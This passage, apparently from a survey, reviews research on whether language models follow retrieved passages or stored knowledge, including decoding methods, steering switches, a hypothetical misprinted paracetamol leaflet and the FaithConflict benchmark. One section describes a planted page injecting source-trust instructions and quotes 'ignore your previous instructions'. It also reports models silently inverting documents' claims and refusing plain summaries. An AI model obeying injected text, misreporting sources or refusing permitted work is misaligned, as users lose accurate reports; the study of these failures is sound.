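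The proportion of each kind of passage mattered as much as the pairing. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on sufficient passages, it answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions that lacked evidence instead of declining. When they trained it only on insufficient passages, it never both answered correctly from the sufficient passage and declined on the insufficient one. When they used equal numbers of each, it did both on 73.4% of the single-fact questions.

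This doesn't establish that an equal mixture is right for a deployed system. PFaithBench contains equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient passages, so it favors models trained on equal numbers. A company whose search nearly always finds the right document would lose more from needless refusals. A system that searches the open web might need more training on passages that don't help.

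## The case for letting the instruction decide which source to use

Which source a model should use depends on the task. Suppose a tenancy agreement requires 90 days' notice, but the model learned in training that tenants usually give 30. A tool that reads contracts should answer 90 when asked how much notice this tenant must give, because the question is about that agreement. A general assistant that finds an outdated profile of Peru's president should instead use its own newer knowledge. Supporters of a switchable model want it to do both jobs, with an instruction or setting that specifies which source to use.

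The right source can also change within a conversation. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a user who gives a model a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the article. The user then asks for criticisms of the argument, and the model should now draw on what it already knows, since the article may present misleading claims as settled fact. *Task Matters* (2025) notes that most research on conflicts between passages and stored knowledge uses questions about a passage, which require the model to rely heavily on it, although other tasks need a different balance.

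Methods such as Context-DPO cannot teach a model to choose its source according to the instruction, because Bi and colleagues always mark the passage's answer as preferred. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that constant reliance on passages is not enough when their quality varies, and calls for continuous control over how much the model relies on them.

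Preference training can easily handle a switch. In the First World War example, one pair can include the instruction "use only the passage" in its prompt, with "Taiwan" as the preferred answer. Another can include "ignore the passage", with "Germany" preferred. The opposite labels no longer contradict each other because the prompts differ. Most work on switches, however, has used prompts, changes to how the model picks its words, or ordinary fine-tuning.

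### Asking in the prompt

The easiest way to switch a model between sources is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several wordings on Natural Questions with swapped answers, using only questions the model had answered correctly without a passage. The most effective single wording was the "Bob" prompt, which Bi and colleagues later used as a baseline. The table gives the memorization ratio, so lower values mean the model followed the passage more.

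| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 44.6 |
| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6 | 26.4 |
| Added instruction to read the passage | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| "Bob said" the passage; question asks for Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| Bob's opinion plus instruction | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| The same, with worked examples that contain false facts | 3.0 | 5.2 |

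Zhou and colleagues reason that a model can recall the one right answer to a factual question without reading the passage, but must read it to say what its narrator, Bob, thinks. In one example, they used a passage edited to say that a performer named Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" when asked who headlined the show, but "Bosco" when asked for Bob's opinion.

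Prompts can also backfire. Worked examples with true facts raised GPT-3.5's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can answer such examples from memory and so learns that it doesn't need to read the passage. The opinion wording did little harm on unedited passages, where the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 92.1% to 91.3%.

The wording also made models decline more often. In a set of 113 recent news questions, the search results did not answer about half. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of these unanswerable questions with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the combined prompt. Llama 2, the smaller model, improved much less, from 14.3% to 36.7%.

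All these wordings push the model toward the passage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the passage was reliable.

### Context-aware decoding

A developer can also change how much the passage counts at the moment the model picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, do this with context-aware decoding, which needs no training. For each token, the model computes its probabilities twice, once with the passage $c$ and question $x$ in the input and once with the question alone. The method combines them:

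$$\tilde p(y) \;\propto\; p(y\mid c,x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The ratio in brackets measures how much more likely the passage makes token $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight that ratio gets. With $\alpha = 0$, the ratio has no effect and the model behaves normally.

Suppose the passage's answer has a probability of 0.3 with the passage and 0.05 without it, while the stored answer has 0.5 with the passage and 0.9 without it. Normally the model gives the stored answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the passage's answer scores $0.3 \times 0.3/0.05 = 1.8$ and the stored answer scores $0.5 \times 0.5/0.9 = 0.28$, so the model gives the passage's answer instead.

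| $\alpha$ | Score, passage's answer | Score, stored answer | Passage's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 66% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 87% |

In this example, the answer flips once $\alpha$ passes about 0.21. A passage that does not change the model's probabilities has no effect at any value of $\alpha$.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA, an open model from early 2023, still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won. They set $\alpha$ to 1 for tests with conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. The method raised the 30-billion-weight LLaMA's score on Natural Questions with swapped answers from 9.6% to 37.7%, and its score on the unedited questions from 23.8% to 34.0%.

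The exception was FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Its 11-billion-parameter version gained 4.1 points on swapped answers but lost 3.0 on unedited ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions. Its stored answers were probably good, so discounting them lowered its score.

Shi and colleagues used only positive values of $\alpha$, which favor the passage. Negative values would favor the model's stored knowledge, and at $\alpha = -1$ the model would answer from memory alone.

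### CK-PLUG: a dial with two ends

*Parameters vs. Context: Fine-Grained Control of Knowledge Reliance in Language Models* (2025), which shares only its main title with the paper that introduced TRACE, presents a dial that turns both ways. The method, CK-PLUG, also tries to leave most tokens alone. It measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure, and compares the value with the passage to the value without it. If the passage makes the model less sure, CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict and gives each candidate the score

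$$\alpha \log p(y\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

This $\alpha$ runs the opposite way from the one in context-aware decoding, so a higher value means more reliance on memory. At 1, only the stored probabilities count, and at 0, only the change caused by the passage counts. At 0.5, the two $\log p(y\mid x)$ terms cancel, leaving half of the ordinary log-probability with the passage, so the most likely token is the same as without CK-PLUG. This explains why the researchers found that this setting stayed close to the baseline.

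The table gives Llama 3 8B's memorization ratio on three tests with false facts.

| Setting | Natural Questions, swapped | ConFiQA | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (passage) | 9.9 | 14.9 | 26.9 |
| Ordinary decoding | 43.5 | 29.2 | 48.9 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (memory) | 71.9 | 62.5 | 76.5 |

The range is wide, but neither extreme makes the model rely on only one source. At the memory setting on Natural Questions, the model still gave the passage's false answer 22.5% of the time. Part of the reason may be that a persuasive false passage can make a model more certain, in which case CK-PLUG would detect no conflict and leave the token unchanged.

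Detection is still necessary. When the researchers adjusted every token at the passage setting, the share of Llama 3's responses containing either answer fell from 83.7% to 53.8%, compared with 82.4% when they used detection. Even so, one published response at the passage setting begins "The Dynastyczal capital Montreal" and moves the Habsburg court to "Pragma" instead of Prague. Scoring only the change caused by the passage penalizes every word that was already likely without it, including correct ones.

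CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets $\alpha$ from the two entropies and favors whichever source leaves the model more certain. For Llama 3, this raised accuracy on ordinary Natural Questions from 45.2% to 46.5% and lowered it on a fact-checking test from 86.4% to 86.1%. The model's certainty seems to be only a weak guide to which source is right.

### Controllable by the passage, not by the user

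*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) uses "controllable" in a different sense, in which the passage controls the answer. Its method, KAFT, which KnowPO later used as a baseline, trains an order of priority that nobody can change afterward: a relevant passage first, then stored knowledge, then an irrelevant passage.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of example. When the passage is relevant, whether true or false, the target is the passage's answer followed by the label "from context". When the passage is irrelevant or missing, the target is the answer the model gave before training, with a label noting that the context was irrelevant or empty. For example, the trained model is given an edited passage and asked which group David Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to. It answers "The Rolling Stones (from context)", so the reader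 can at least see where the answer came from.

KAFT made Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM follow conflicting passages 24 times as often, and avoid answers drawn from irrelevant passages six times as often, as ordinary fine-tuning on noisy data, which trained the model to give the reference answer even when the passage did not support it. Clean data mattered a great deal. A 62-billion-weight version trained without false passages followed conflicting ones 33% of the time, and this rose to 52% when the researchers also removed TriviaQA, whose passages often did not support the answer.

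The researchers suggest extending the order to several sources, ranking some passages above the model's own knowledge and others below it. This would suit an operator who trusts an internal database more than the web, but the operator would have to set the ranking during training.

### DisentQA: both answers at once

If a model answers from both the passage and memory, the reader can choose between the two answers. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to write a "contextual" answer from the passage and then a "parametric" answer from memory. For each Natural Questions item, they varied the passage and kept the parametric answer fixed.

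| Passage | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Ukraine borders Belarus and Romania | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Edited: Brazil borders them | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty or unrelated | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

All three kinds of training example were necessary. When the passage was false, the model's answer from the passage should differ from its answer from memory, and the fully trained model gave the same answer for both only 18.5% of the time. That figure rose to 92.5% when the empty and unrelated passages were left out of training, and to 99.7% when the edited passages were left out. On false passages, the full model's answers from the passage were also more accurate than those of a model trained only on original passages (84.9% against 66.8%), though they were about one point less accurate on true passages.

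The parametric answer still depends partly on the passage. It should stay the same whatever the passage contains, but its accuracy was 31.1% with an empty passage and 44.7% with a false one. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model picks up hints from the edited text. Sometimes it also repeated the false name. For example, given a text that credits psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, the model named Remak in both its contextual and parametric answers.

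The training targets for the parametric answer were the dataset's reference answers, which the model may not have known beforehand. On questions whose answers did not appear in the training data, accuracy with an empty passage fell to 7.4%. The parametric answers the model outputs therefore come partly from what it memorized during this training.

### A switch and where it sits in the network

Minder and colleagues took the most direct approach to training a model to switch sources on instruction. Each training item combines a false passage, such as "Paris is in England", with a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The same passage and question appear with both instructions, and the correct answer is "France" under the first and "England" under the second. They used ordinary fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, without preference pairs.

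Pair accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always copies the passage scores zero. Trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 reached 85–95%. Without this training, Llama 3.1 8B reached about 88% when given ten worked examples in the prompt. Performance dropped on questions that required an extra reasoning step, and dropped sharply on arithmetic. In an arithmetic item, the passage might state that 5 = 9 and the question might ask for (5+1)/2, so the passage-based answer is 5 and the ordinary one is 3.

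The researchers then looked for the place where Llama makes the choice:

1. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction.
2. They copied the output of some attention blocks, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in both directions.
3. The answers themselves became likely only in later layers, around layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers carry the choice of source and the later ones fetch the answer.
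4. They searched the model's internal representation after layer 16 for a single direction that holds the choice.

A direction here is a vector $u$ of length 1. To operate the switch, the researchers replace the representation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + k\,u$$

which removes whatever value $h$ had along $u$ and puts in the value $k$. They set $k$ to 6 for the passage and −6 for memory, and removed the instruction from the prompt.

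On the fine-tuned Llama, this gave a pair accuracy of 83%, against 95% with written instructions. The same direction also worked on some other versions of Llama. It reached 73% on the standard chat version, which had never been trained on the task and did far worse with written instructions. It worked on the original base model when the prompt included ten examples, but scored 0% without them. It had little effect on a fine-tuned copy of the base model. Gemma 2 and Mistral each had a usable direction of their own.

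Minder and colleagues conclude that the direction is fundamental to how models choose between sources. They also report that both training and steering worked less well when the model could not copy its answer straight from the passage.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) tests whether such a direction concerns conflict or just how much attention a model pays to its input. The researchers derived one direction by comparing runs without a passage to runs with a conflicting passage, and a control direction by using an irrelevant passage instead. The table shows how often the model chose the intended answer, in percent.

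| Test | Toward memory: unsteered → steered | Control | Toward passage: unsteered → steered | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 → 86.5 | 74.0 | 81.7 → 96.5 | 83.2 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 → 73.5 | 62.1 | 27.4 → 44.5 | 34.0 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 → 84.1 | 75.3 | 29.7 → 57.0 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 → 54.4 | 49.1 | 60.8 → 64.1 | 55.1 |

The direction from conflicts did better than the control in every comparison, which supports the researchers' view that it captures more than general sensitivity to context. But on ParaConflict the control produced over 80% of the gain toward memory. When these switches push the model toward memory, much of their effect may come from making it disregard its input.

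### Switches trained with preference pairs

Preference training has also produced a subtler switch, based on a source's stated reliability. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trains a model to change its answer when the source's stated reliability is higher than the model's confidence in that answer. For example, a model that is 70% sure should keep its answer if the source is described as 60% reliable, but change it if the source is described as 90% reliable.

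After preference training, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training and 72% when the researchers stated the rule in the prompt. Worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy to 46%. The trained model also required more reliability when its own confidence was higher, in line with the rule. Training the model to imitate the same responses, without rejected ones, did not produce the switch. This differs from Minder and colleagues' result, perhaps because weighing two quantities is harder to learn by imitation than obeying a command.

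With this design, the user no longer has to say which source to use, but someone still has to supply an accurate reliability figure for each passage, and few websites provide one.

### Who chooses, and what the choice can achieve

Users often do not know whether the model should follow the retrieved passages or its stored knowledge. Someone who asks who is president of Peru cannot tell in advance whether the search will return a current report or an outdated profile, and does not know the answer well enough to check. An operator can choose more easily when a tool has one purpose. A law firm can set its contract reader to always follow the document, but no single setting suits every question put to a general assistant with web search.

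A switch also doesn't indicate which source is true. Suppose that in 100 conflicts the passage is right in 70, the model's memory in 20 and neither in 10 (invented figures). A perfectly obedient model would answer 70 correctly when set to the passage and 20 when set to memory. Reaching 90 would require choosing the right source whenever there is one, and the switch does not help with that choice. High pair accuracy shows only that a model follows the instruction. That may be enough for reading contracts, because a tool that openly reports what a document states is not claiming that the document is true.

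One setting for the whole input is also too coarse when a search returns five passages and one is wrong. Ranking sources or giving each a reliability figure, as in the two designs above, would handle that case better.

The memory setting is also less reliable if the passage stays in the input. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests on six models in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made them disregard their stored answer in over 60% of cases. An operator who wants an answer purely from memory can get it more reliably by leaving the passage out. The memory setting is mainly useful when the model needs the passage for something else, such as criticizing an article it has just summarized.

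### Keeping the passage away from the switch

When a sentence in the prompt tells the model which source to use, the model receives that sentence and the retrieved passage as one stream of text. A planted page could include its own instruction to trust the context, and a model trained to obey such instructions may obey it. In the training and tests that Minder and colleagues describe, the instruction always comes from the experimenters, so a model could score well without learning whose instructions to follow. A reliability figure in the prompt has the same weakness if a page can state its own. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) shows that adding text to a document can make a model follow that document more.

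Controls outside the text are safer in this respect. A passage cannot change the value of $\alpha$ in context-aware decoding or the value that software writes into layer 16, although a more convincing passage can still have more influence on the answer at a given setting. For switches in the prompt, developers could add training pairs in which the passage contains a false instruction about sources and the preferred response follows the operator's instruction instead. The training data would have to mark where the operator's text ends and the retrieved text begins, and the deployed system would have to preserve that boundary even when a retrieved page imitates it.

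## The case for separating what a source says from what is true

With a switch between retrieved passages and stored knowledge, someone chooses in advance which one the model uses, and the reader gets one answer. A model can instead report what the passage states and then give its own answer separately. The argument for doing so is that an answer can be faithful to the passage but false, or true but unfaithful to it, and a reader often needs to know which.

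### Support and truth

An answer is faithful to its context if the supplied text supports it, and truthful if it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured both in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four from language models and one from a BBC journalist. Annotators marked any words in the summaries that the article did not support, then checked whether the models' summaries containing such words were true, using Wikipedia or Google where necessary.

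One article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article did not mention the year. Overall, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained something that the article did not support. The best model's figure was 73.1%, but only about one in nine of its summaries with unsupported content was true. Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true.

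They report that researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is missing from its article, and they accept such additions themselves. But they required annotators to count any summary that contradicted its article as false, which assumes that the article is right. A summary that corrected a mistake in its article without saying so would therefore fail both tests.

Other work measures only whether a source supports what a model wrote. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard that annotators use to judge this, called Attributable to Identified Sources. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) applies a similar idea to GopherCite, a question-answering system that backs its answers with quotations. A program checks that each quotation is word for word,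 and people judge whether it supports the answer. Their ratings train a reward model, which the system also uses to decline a question when it has little confidence in its answer. Neither check establishes that the source is right, so an exact quotation of a false statement can pass both.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, start from the world instead of the source. They also separate truthfulness from honesty:

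$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,\big(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\big) \qquad \text{Honest: } \forall S\,\big(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\big)$$

A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. In late summer 2026, a model whose training data ends in mid-2025 can honestly name Boluarte as Peru's president, but the statement is false. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because it is unclear what it means for a current AI system to believe something.

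Since no system is always right, "Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. It treats a falsehood as probably not negligent if an outside source misled the system. That excuse seems weaker when the model has the right answer stored and repeats the source's wrong one anyway.

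### Asserting a claim and reporting it

Suppose a shop's sign lists an outdated closing time of six. A person who tells a friend "the shop closes at six" is asserting something false, but one who says "according to the sign, the shop closes at six" is making a true report, because a report is true whenever the source contains the claim.

A short answer without attribution doesn't show whether the model is reporting what a source says or claiming that it is true. When a model reads ConFiQA's edited passage and answers "South America" to the question about Kyiv, it could be reporting the passage or making a false claim about geography. The score $P_c$ counts both as successes. Context-DPO's preferred responses are longer, but they also state the false facts as true, so training on them doesn't teach a model to attribute a claim to its source.

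The wording of an attribution can also misrepresent the source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents whose claims the models' stored knowledge supported or contradicted. They count it as a failure when a summary says a document "alleges" a finding that the document calls "confirmed", because this expresses less certainty than the source. They also count inserting a word such as "debunked". "According to the report, the study confirmed the finding" attributes the claim without weakening it.

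### A leaflet with the wrong dose

Suppose that a leaflet for 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets has a misprint. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight tablets, but the leaflet allows 16, which could cause serious liver damage. A model has the leaflet in its input and the correct limit in its weights. It could respond in four ways:

- **Silent copy:** "Adults can take up to 16 tablets in 24 hours."
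- **Silent correction:** "Adults can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours."
- **Report with a separate disclaimer:** "According to the leaflet, adults can take up to 16 tablets in 24 hours. Note, not from the leaflet: the usual limit is eight, so this looks like a dangerous error. Ask a pharmacist."
- **Refusal:** "I can't help with that."

The user might ask "Summarize this leaflet" or "What dose should I take?" The table judges each response by both standards.

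| Response | Summary: faithful? | Summary: truthful? | Dose: faithful? | Dose: truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent copy | Yes | Yes, if the reader takes it as a report | Yes | No |
| Silent correction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Report with disclaimer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | Gives no summary | Makes no false claim | Gives no answer | Makes no false claim |

The silent correction gives the right dose, but as a summary it is both unfaithful and untruthful, because a summary describes the leaflet's contents and this leaflet does not set a limit of eight. The same sentence is true as an answer to the question about dose. However, it does not warn the patient that the leaflet is wrong, and the patient may read the leaflet again later.

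Repeating a source's error without flagging it is acceptable in a summary only under a narrow standard of truthfulness. Evans and colleagues describe a broader standard, under which a system also avoids misleading people with true statements. A model that has stored the correct limit but repeats the source's figure of 16 without comment arguably fails that standard, even if everyone understands that it is summarizing.

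A refusal cannot be false, but it leaves the patient with only the misprinted leaflet to rely on. Evans and colleagues would almost always let a system stay silent. They note, however, that a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies their definitions, so developers also need to aim for usefulness. Zahraei and colleagues count refusing to summarize as a failure, though one the user can easily see.

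The report with a disclaimer meets both standards for both requests, but it puts the leaflet's number first, which suits only the summary. Someone asking what to take should see the safe number first: "No more than eight in 24 hours. Your leaflet gives 16, which looks like an error."

### The proofreader and the patient

Some readers need the document as written. Suppose a proofreader at the drug company asks for a summary of the leaflet before it goes to print. If the model silently changes 16 to eight, the proofreader won't see the mistake and the company will print it. A lawyer for an injured patient also needs to know what instructions the leaflet contained. In an example from Zahraei and colleagues, a tool that extracts information from clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even when they conflict with medical knowledge.

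A silent correction also hides the model's own mistakes. If the tablets contained 250 mg instead of 500 mg, a limit of 16 would be correct, because 16 × 250 mg is 4 grams. A model that overlooked the strength and changed the number to eight would make an accurate summary wrong, and a reader without the leaflet could not notice.

Other readers will act on the answer. A patient with a headache who asks how many tablets to take wants a safe number, and an answer of 16 could injure them even though it matches the leaflet. The patient is also unlikely to catch the error, since anyone who already knew the limit would have had little reason to ask.

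Zahraei and colleagues separate these cases by the type of question. They think the model should report a document's claims faithfully when a user asks what it says, but intervene when a user asks what to do, as in "should I drink bleach?" This is a sensible default, but the wording of a request doesn't always show how the reader will use the answer. A patient might ask for a summary of a long leaflet, read "up to 16 tablets" and take that many.

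These arguments are compatible because both readers are harmed by something the model leaves out. The proofreader needs to know that the leaflet gives 16, and the patient needs to know that 16 is wrong.

### Reporting first, disagreeing separately

A model can serve both readers by reporting the source accurately and stating its disagreement in a separate, clearly marked note. Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful, but not a summary that breaks off partway to correct the source, because the reader can no longer easily tell which parts came from the source. They argue that developers need preference data in which representing a source and responding to it are separate obligations.

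For the leaflet, such data could include the following pairs:

| Leaflet | Request | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (16 tablets) | Summarize | Report of 16, with a separate note | Silent copy |
| Wrong (16 tablets) | Summarize | Report of 16, with a separate note | Silent correction |
| Wrong (16 tablets) | What dose? | Eight, with a warning about the leaflet | Silent copy |
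| Right (8 tablets) | Summarize | Plain report of eight | Report of eight, with a needless warning |

The last row is meant to stop the model from learning to attach a warning to everything. Building these pairs requires knowing which leaflets are wrong, so this approach, like RPO, needs reference answers.

Telling a model to be faithful can work against the proposal. Zahraei and colleagues tried an instruction that told models not to add any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" to their summaries. This helped many models, but the faithfulness of Google's Gemma 3 12B on sensitive topics fell by 26.3 percentage points. Gemma had often restated sensitive claims and added a separate disclaimer, and the instruction ruled out disclaimers along with corrections. Developers who want a model to report sources accurately and also disagree openly therefore have to ask for both.

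### What the extra note costs

The simplest drawback of adding notes about errors is length. One note about a dangerous dose is worth reading, but a summary of a long, error-filled document could contain a dozen. Some software also can't accept notes. A program that copies the dose from each leaflet into a database needs a number, and a sentence questioning the dose could break it. The developer could add a second field for warnings, but someone would have to read them.

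False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose a model checks 1,000 leaflets, of which 20 contain a wrong dose, and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones (invented figures). It would flag 18 leaflets correctly and 49 wrongly, so only 27% of its warnings would be justified. Readers who keep finding that the leaflet was right will start to skip the warnings, including the 18 correct ones. The share of justified warnings falls as real errors become rarer. If only two of the 1,000 leaflets were wrong, it would be less than 4%.

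Some evidence suggests that models can be too suspicious of accurate documents. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarizing, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents whose claims were supposed to match its stored knowledge. It often treated a document as a parody or a thought experiment. The documents were artificial, which may have encouraged this, but a model with the same habit would add many needless notes.

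The note can also be wrong because the model's knowledge is out of date. A model with training data from mid-2025 might accurately summarize the July 2026 news report on Fujimori's inauguration and then add, "Note: the president of Peru is Dina Boluarte." The reader would have been better off without the note. By the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, the note is probably negligent if the article shows its date, because the model had enough information to suspect that its knowledge was out of date.

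A better note would be "My training data ends in mid-2025 and has Boluarte as president, so this may have changed since." This is true, and the reader can easily discount it. For a question like this one, though, it may be best to leave the note out. Stating the date of the model's training data helps most with facts that change on a known schedule, and less with medical advice, where the reader may not know whether the guidance has changed since then.

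Finally, a separate note leaves the decision to the reader. The proofreader can check the official dose and correct the leaflet, but a patient at home at night may not know which of the two numbers to follow. The model has to tell the patient clearly which one to use, and that advice is reliable only if the model correctly judges which source is right.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users. Quoted text and tool outputs, such as retrieved web pages, have no authority by default. Under an earlier version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, any instructions inside such material "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions".

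This ranking covers what a model should do if a leaflet contains the sentence "ignore your previous instructions", but not whether the model should believe the dose the leaflet gives, because the dose is information and not an instruction.

The *Model Spec* comes closer to the leaflet problem when it lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but carries it out badly. Its remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Reporting the leaflet's dose with a separate disclaimer fits that guidance well, but copying it without comment in reply to "What dose should I take?" does not. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, which describes how it intends them to behave.

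In a later update to the document on August 18, 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This guidance could apply to the leaflet when a patient repeats the misprint in a question, such as "The limit is 16 tablets and I've had eight today, so can I take two more?"

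## Does ordinary preference training make models less faithful to their sources?

Most chat models go through preference training before release, using pairs of answers in which the more helpful and harmless one is preferred. If this ordinary training makes models misreport their documents, developers may need methods such as Context-DPO partly to undo its effects, and changing the ordinary pairs might also work. If ordinary training isn't the cause, dedicated faithfulness training has to correct a weakness that comes from somewhere else.

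Zahraei and colleagues argue that ordinary training does cause damage, and they built a dataset called FaithConflict to measure it.

### FaithConflict and the FaithGap

FaithConflict contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in a pair share a template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Only the claim differs, so it might be that the Earth orbits the Sun in the confirming version and that the Sun orbits the Earth in the opposing version. The model has to summarize the document in one sentence.

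| Group | Pairs | Example of an opposing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (health and science misinformation, stereotypes) | 386 | COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA |
| Facts and mathematics | 248 | The integral of $x^3$ is $x^4 + C$ |
| Contested questions | 306 | Brain activity alone produces consciousness |

Another model, Qwen2.5 32B, compares each summary with its document and gives it one of eight labels, two of which count as faithful. One is a plain report of the claim. The other is a transparent disclaimer, which reports the claim and adds a clearly separate note that it may be wrong. For example, a summary might report that a study linked the MMR vaccine to autism, then note in brackets that this contradicts established evidence.

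The most serious failure is silent inversion, in which the summary reverses the document's claim and presents the result as the document's own conclusion. Given a document concluding that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o reported that the study had found evidence against that claim. The summary is correct about radiation but misleads the reader about what the document concluded. The silent correction of the paracetamol leaflet would also count as silent inversion, whether or not it is dishonest.

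The main score is

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{FaithRate}_{\text{opposing}},$$

where FaithRate is the percentage of summaries with either of the two faithful labels. Llama 3.1 70B faithfully summarized 95.7% of the confirming documents and 69.6% of the opposing ones, so its FaithGap is 26.1 points. The subtraction removes errors that have nothing to do with the claim, since a model that simply summarizes badly should do so in both versions.

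Scoring every model on the same pairs assumes that they all agree with the confirming claims and disagree with the opposing ones. That assumption is safe for claims about the Earth's orbit but less so for claims about a hard calculus problem.

### The gap at each stage of training

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models from eight families. All had a positive gap, from 3.8 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 32.3. Within a family, larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion weights and 26.1 with 70 billion. Similarly, larger models tended to follow ConFiQA's false passages less.

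The best evidence on training comes from Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, two families of open models whose developers publish the models saved between training stages. The models first go through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate example responses, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

| Model | FaithGap after fine-tuning | FaithGap after DPO | FaithGap after RLVR | Opposing documents summarized faithfully, before → after DPO (%) |
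|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 89.6 → 70.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 92.9 → 65.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 94.3 → 86.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 86.6 → 71.9 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. RLVR then reduced it in two models and left it almost unchanged in the other two.

DPO also made the failures harder to notice. Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarized 90.9% of the opposing safety documents after fine-tuning but only 36.3% after DPO, while the share it silently inverted rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed on many of these documents, but it refused 46.6% and inverted only 1.3%. The FaithGap counts refusals and inversions equally, although only refusals are visible to the reader.

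Averaged over all 22 checkpoints, the gap was 30.7 points on safety documents, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a document only when it has a confident belief about the subject. But their contested group includes a document claiming that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated for political purposes. Most models probably have a firm view on that, so confidence may not be the whole explanation.

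Neither the paper's summary nor the table above shows what the models were like before fine-tuning. Zahraei and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning produces about 40–45% of the final gap, assuming there was no gap before it. They did include a pretrained model in a separate test, which measured how often each OLMo-3 7B checkpoint scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one from a fixed set. On safety documents, the pretrained model did this more often than the final model, and the rate dropped sharply at the DPO stage. All the checkpoints still favored faithful summaries more than half the time.

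### DPO or the preference data

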